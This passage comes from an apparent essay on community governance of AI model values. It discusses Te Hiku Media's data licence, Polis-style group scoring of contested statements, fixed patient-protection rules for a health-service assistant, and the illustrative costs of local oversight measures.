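A community can also exercise authority by setting terms for its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading phrases. Over ten days in 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of labelled speech, which Te Hiku used to build speech recognition for the language.

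Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence for the recordings instead of releasing them openly. Under the licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the data for the people it came from. An organisation that wants access must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass benefits back to Māori. A community with no processors can use such a licence to influence who builds a model and for what purpose.

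The licence covers only the data Te Hiku holds. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper, released in 2022, partly on te reo Māori audio from the internet, and Te Hiku publicly objected. A data licence also can't determine what a model tends to output once someone has lawfully trained it.

Te Hiku's approach conflicts with the standard set by Project Greenhouse. A model trained on these recordings could never count as fully open and sovereign, because part of its upstream graph would be private. But the community's control depends on that privacy. A better standard for local authority would require that the people affected be able to inspect and rerun each step, or appoint someone who can, but not that everyone have the same access.

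Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, makes a broader case for openness in *Decolonial AI Alignment*. He argues that companies that train one set of values into a model for everyone repeat a colonial habit of treating their own morality as universal. He proposes that developers release models so that others can change them, let society help set the values, and accept moral knowledge from traditions the field has left out. He draws on the Hindu idea of viśeṣa-dharma, in which right and wrong depend partly on a person's situation.

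A weight release provides only the first of these. Varshney's argument is also stronger against a single global default than for any local default, because a ministry can impose its morality on a village just as a foreign company can.

### Disagreement and minorities

Members of a community rarely agree on what a model should be rewarded for. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked volunteers at two Swiss universities to label 800 questions as controversial or not, all the labellers agreed on just 52 per cent, even though they worked in similar places and were judging only whether a subject was sensitive.

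Majority voting would settle such disagreements in favour of larger groups. Polis partly remedies this by multiplying together the shares of each group that support a statement. Suppose 800 voters belong to one group and 200 to another. The table compares two statements and omits Polis's small correction for low vote counts.

| | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Support overall | Group score |
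|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest calling a relative | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Ask the patient who should be involved | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The first statement would win a simple vote, while the second has the better group score. But the tool finds groups from voting patterns, so it won't protect a minority too small or scattered to form one. In a district where three patients in a hundred have a violent relative, their votes would probably be lost in a larger group.

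Requiring consensus can also leave contested questions unsettled, as it did in the 2023 exercise. Participants proposed that an AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and also that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement won support across both opinion groups, so the constitution included neither. The health service wants to settle a similar question. If its local process doesn't settle it, the model will still have to answer patients, and its answers will reflect whatever leaning the upstream developer gave it.

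The service can avoid some of these conflicts by having the assistant begin with "Who would you like to involve in this decision?" The man with the broken hip and a woman hiding an injury from her husband can then get different advice under the same rule. Other conflicts remain, such as what to do when a confused patient changes his mind from day to day.

Where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, the service should set some rules that no vote can change. One might be that the assistant never presses a patient who has said he wants to decide alone, and another that it never suggests telling relatives something the patient wants kept private. In the points scheme, a majority could gradually lower the value of respecting such a wish until other points outweighed it. The service should therefore fail any answer that breaks one of these rules, whatever else it does well, and have people from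 the groups most at risk test separately for breaches.

Local control is easier to defend when the people it could harm can challenge it. A patient in the district has no way to appeal to Alibaba, whose defaults can also fail minorities. Some people would still rather leave these protections to the upstream developer, and a foreign developer's defaults may sometimes protect a patient from his neighbours.

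### The requirements in order of cost

The table gives rough costs for the health service, assuming $40 an hour for people's time and $2 an hour for a processor. The costs would be much higher for a ministry serving a whole country.

| Requirement | Illustrative cost | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A right to modify the model | Nothing, with a permissive licence | The upstream developer forbids a change that patients need |
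| Local judgements | $2,000 for 50 hours on 1,000 pairs of answers | The reward repeats the preferences of a foreign model or the service's managers |
| Independent testing | $7,200 for three outsiders to judge two versions on 600 cases | The service approves an assistant that still gives the old advice |
| Access to computing | $17,500 a year for one processor | The service can see a fault but can't retrain or run the model |
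| Training records | $28,000 for an experiment that repeats a late pretraining phase with and without a change | Nobody can find the cause of an unwanted leaning |
| An institution that can decide and revise | $70,000 a year for a panel of 24 and a half-time organiser | The objective stays with whoever wrote it first, even after the people affected object |

The figure for training records covers two runs of 100 billion tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model and ten weeks of one person's work. It applies only if a fully open model of adequate quality already exists. If the service had to pretrain its own model to create those records, they would become by far the most expensive item, at about $390,000 for computing alone on the earlier estimate. Supporting a shared open model makes more sense for most local developers than training their own.

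The panel's cost includes four paid days a year for each member. The panel should include patients, carers and clinicians, with places for people whom a majority might overlook. If it can only advise, managers can ignore its advice and release the assistant unchanged, so it should also be able to see the test results, block an update, order a return to an earlier version and spend part of the retraining budget. Patients need a way to complain to it about a particular answer, and the rules should expire after a set period, perhaps two years, unless the panel renews them.
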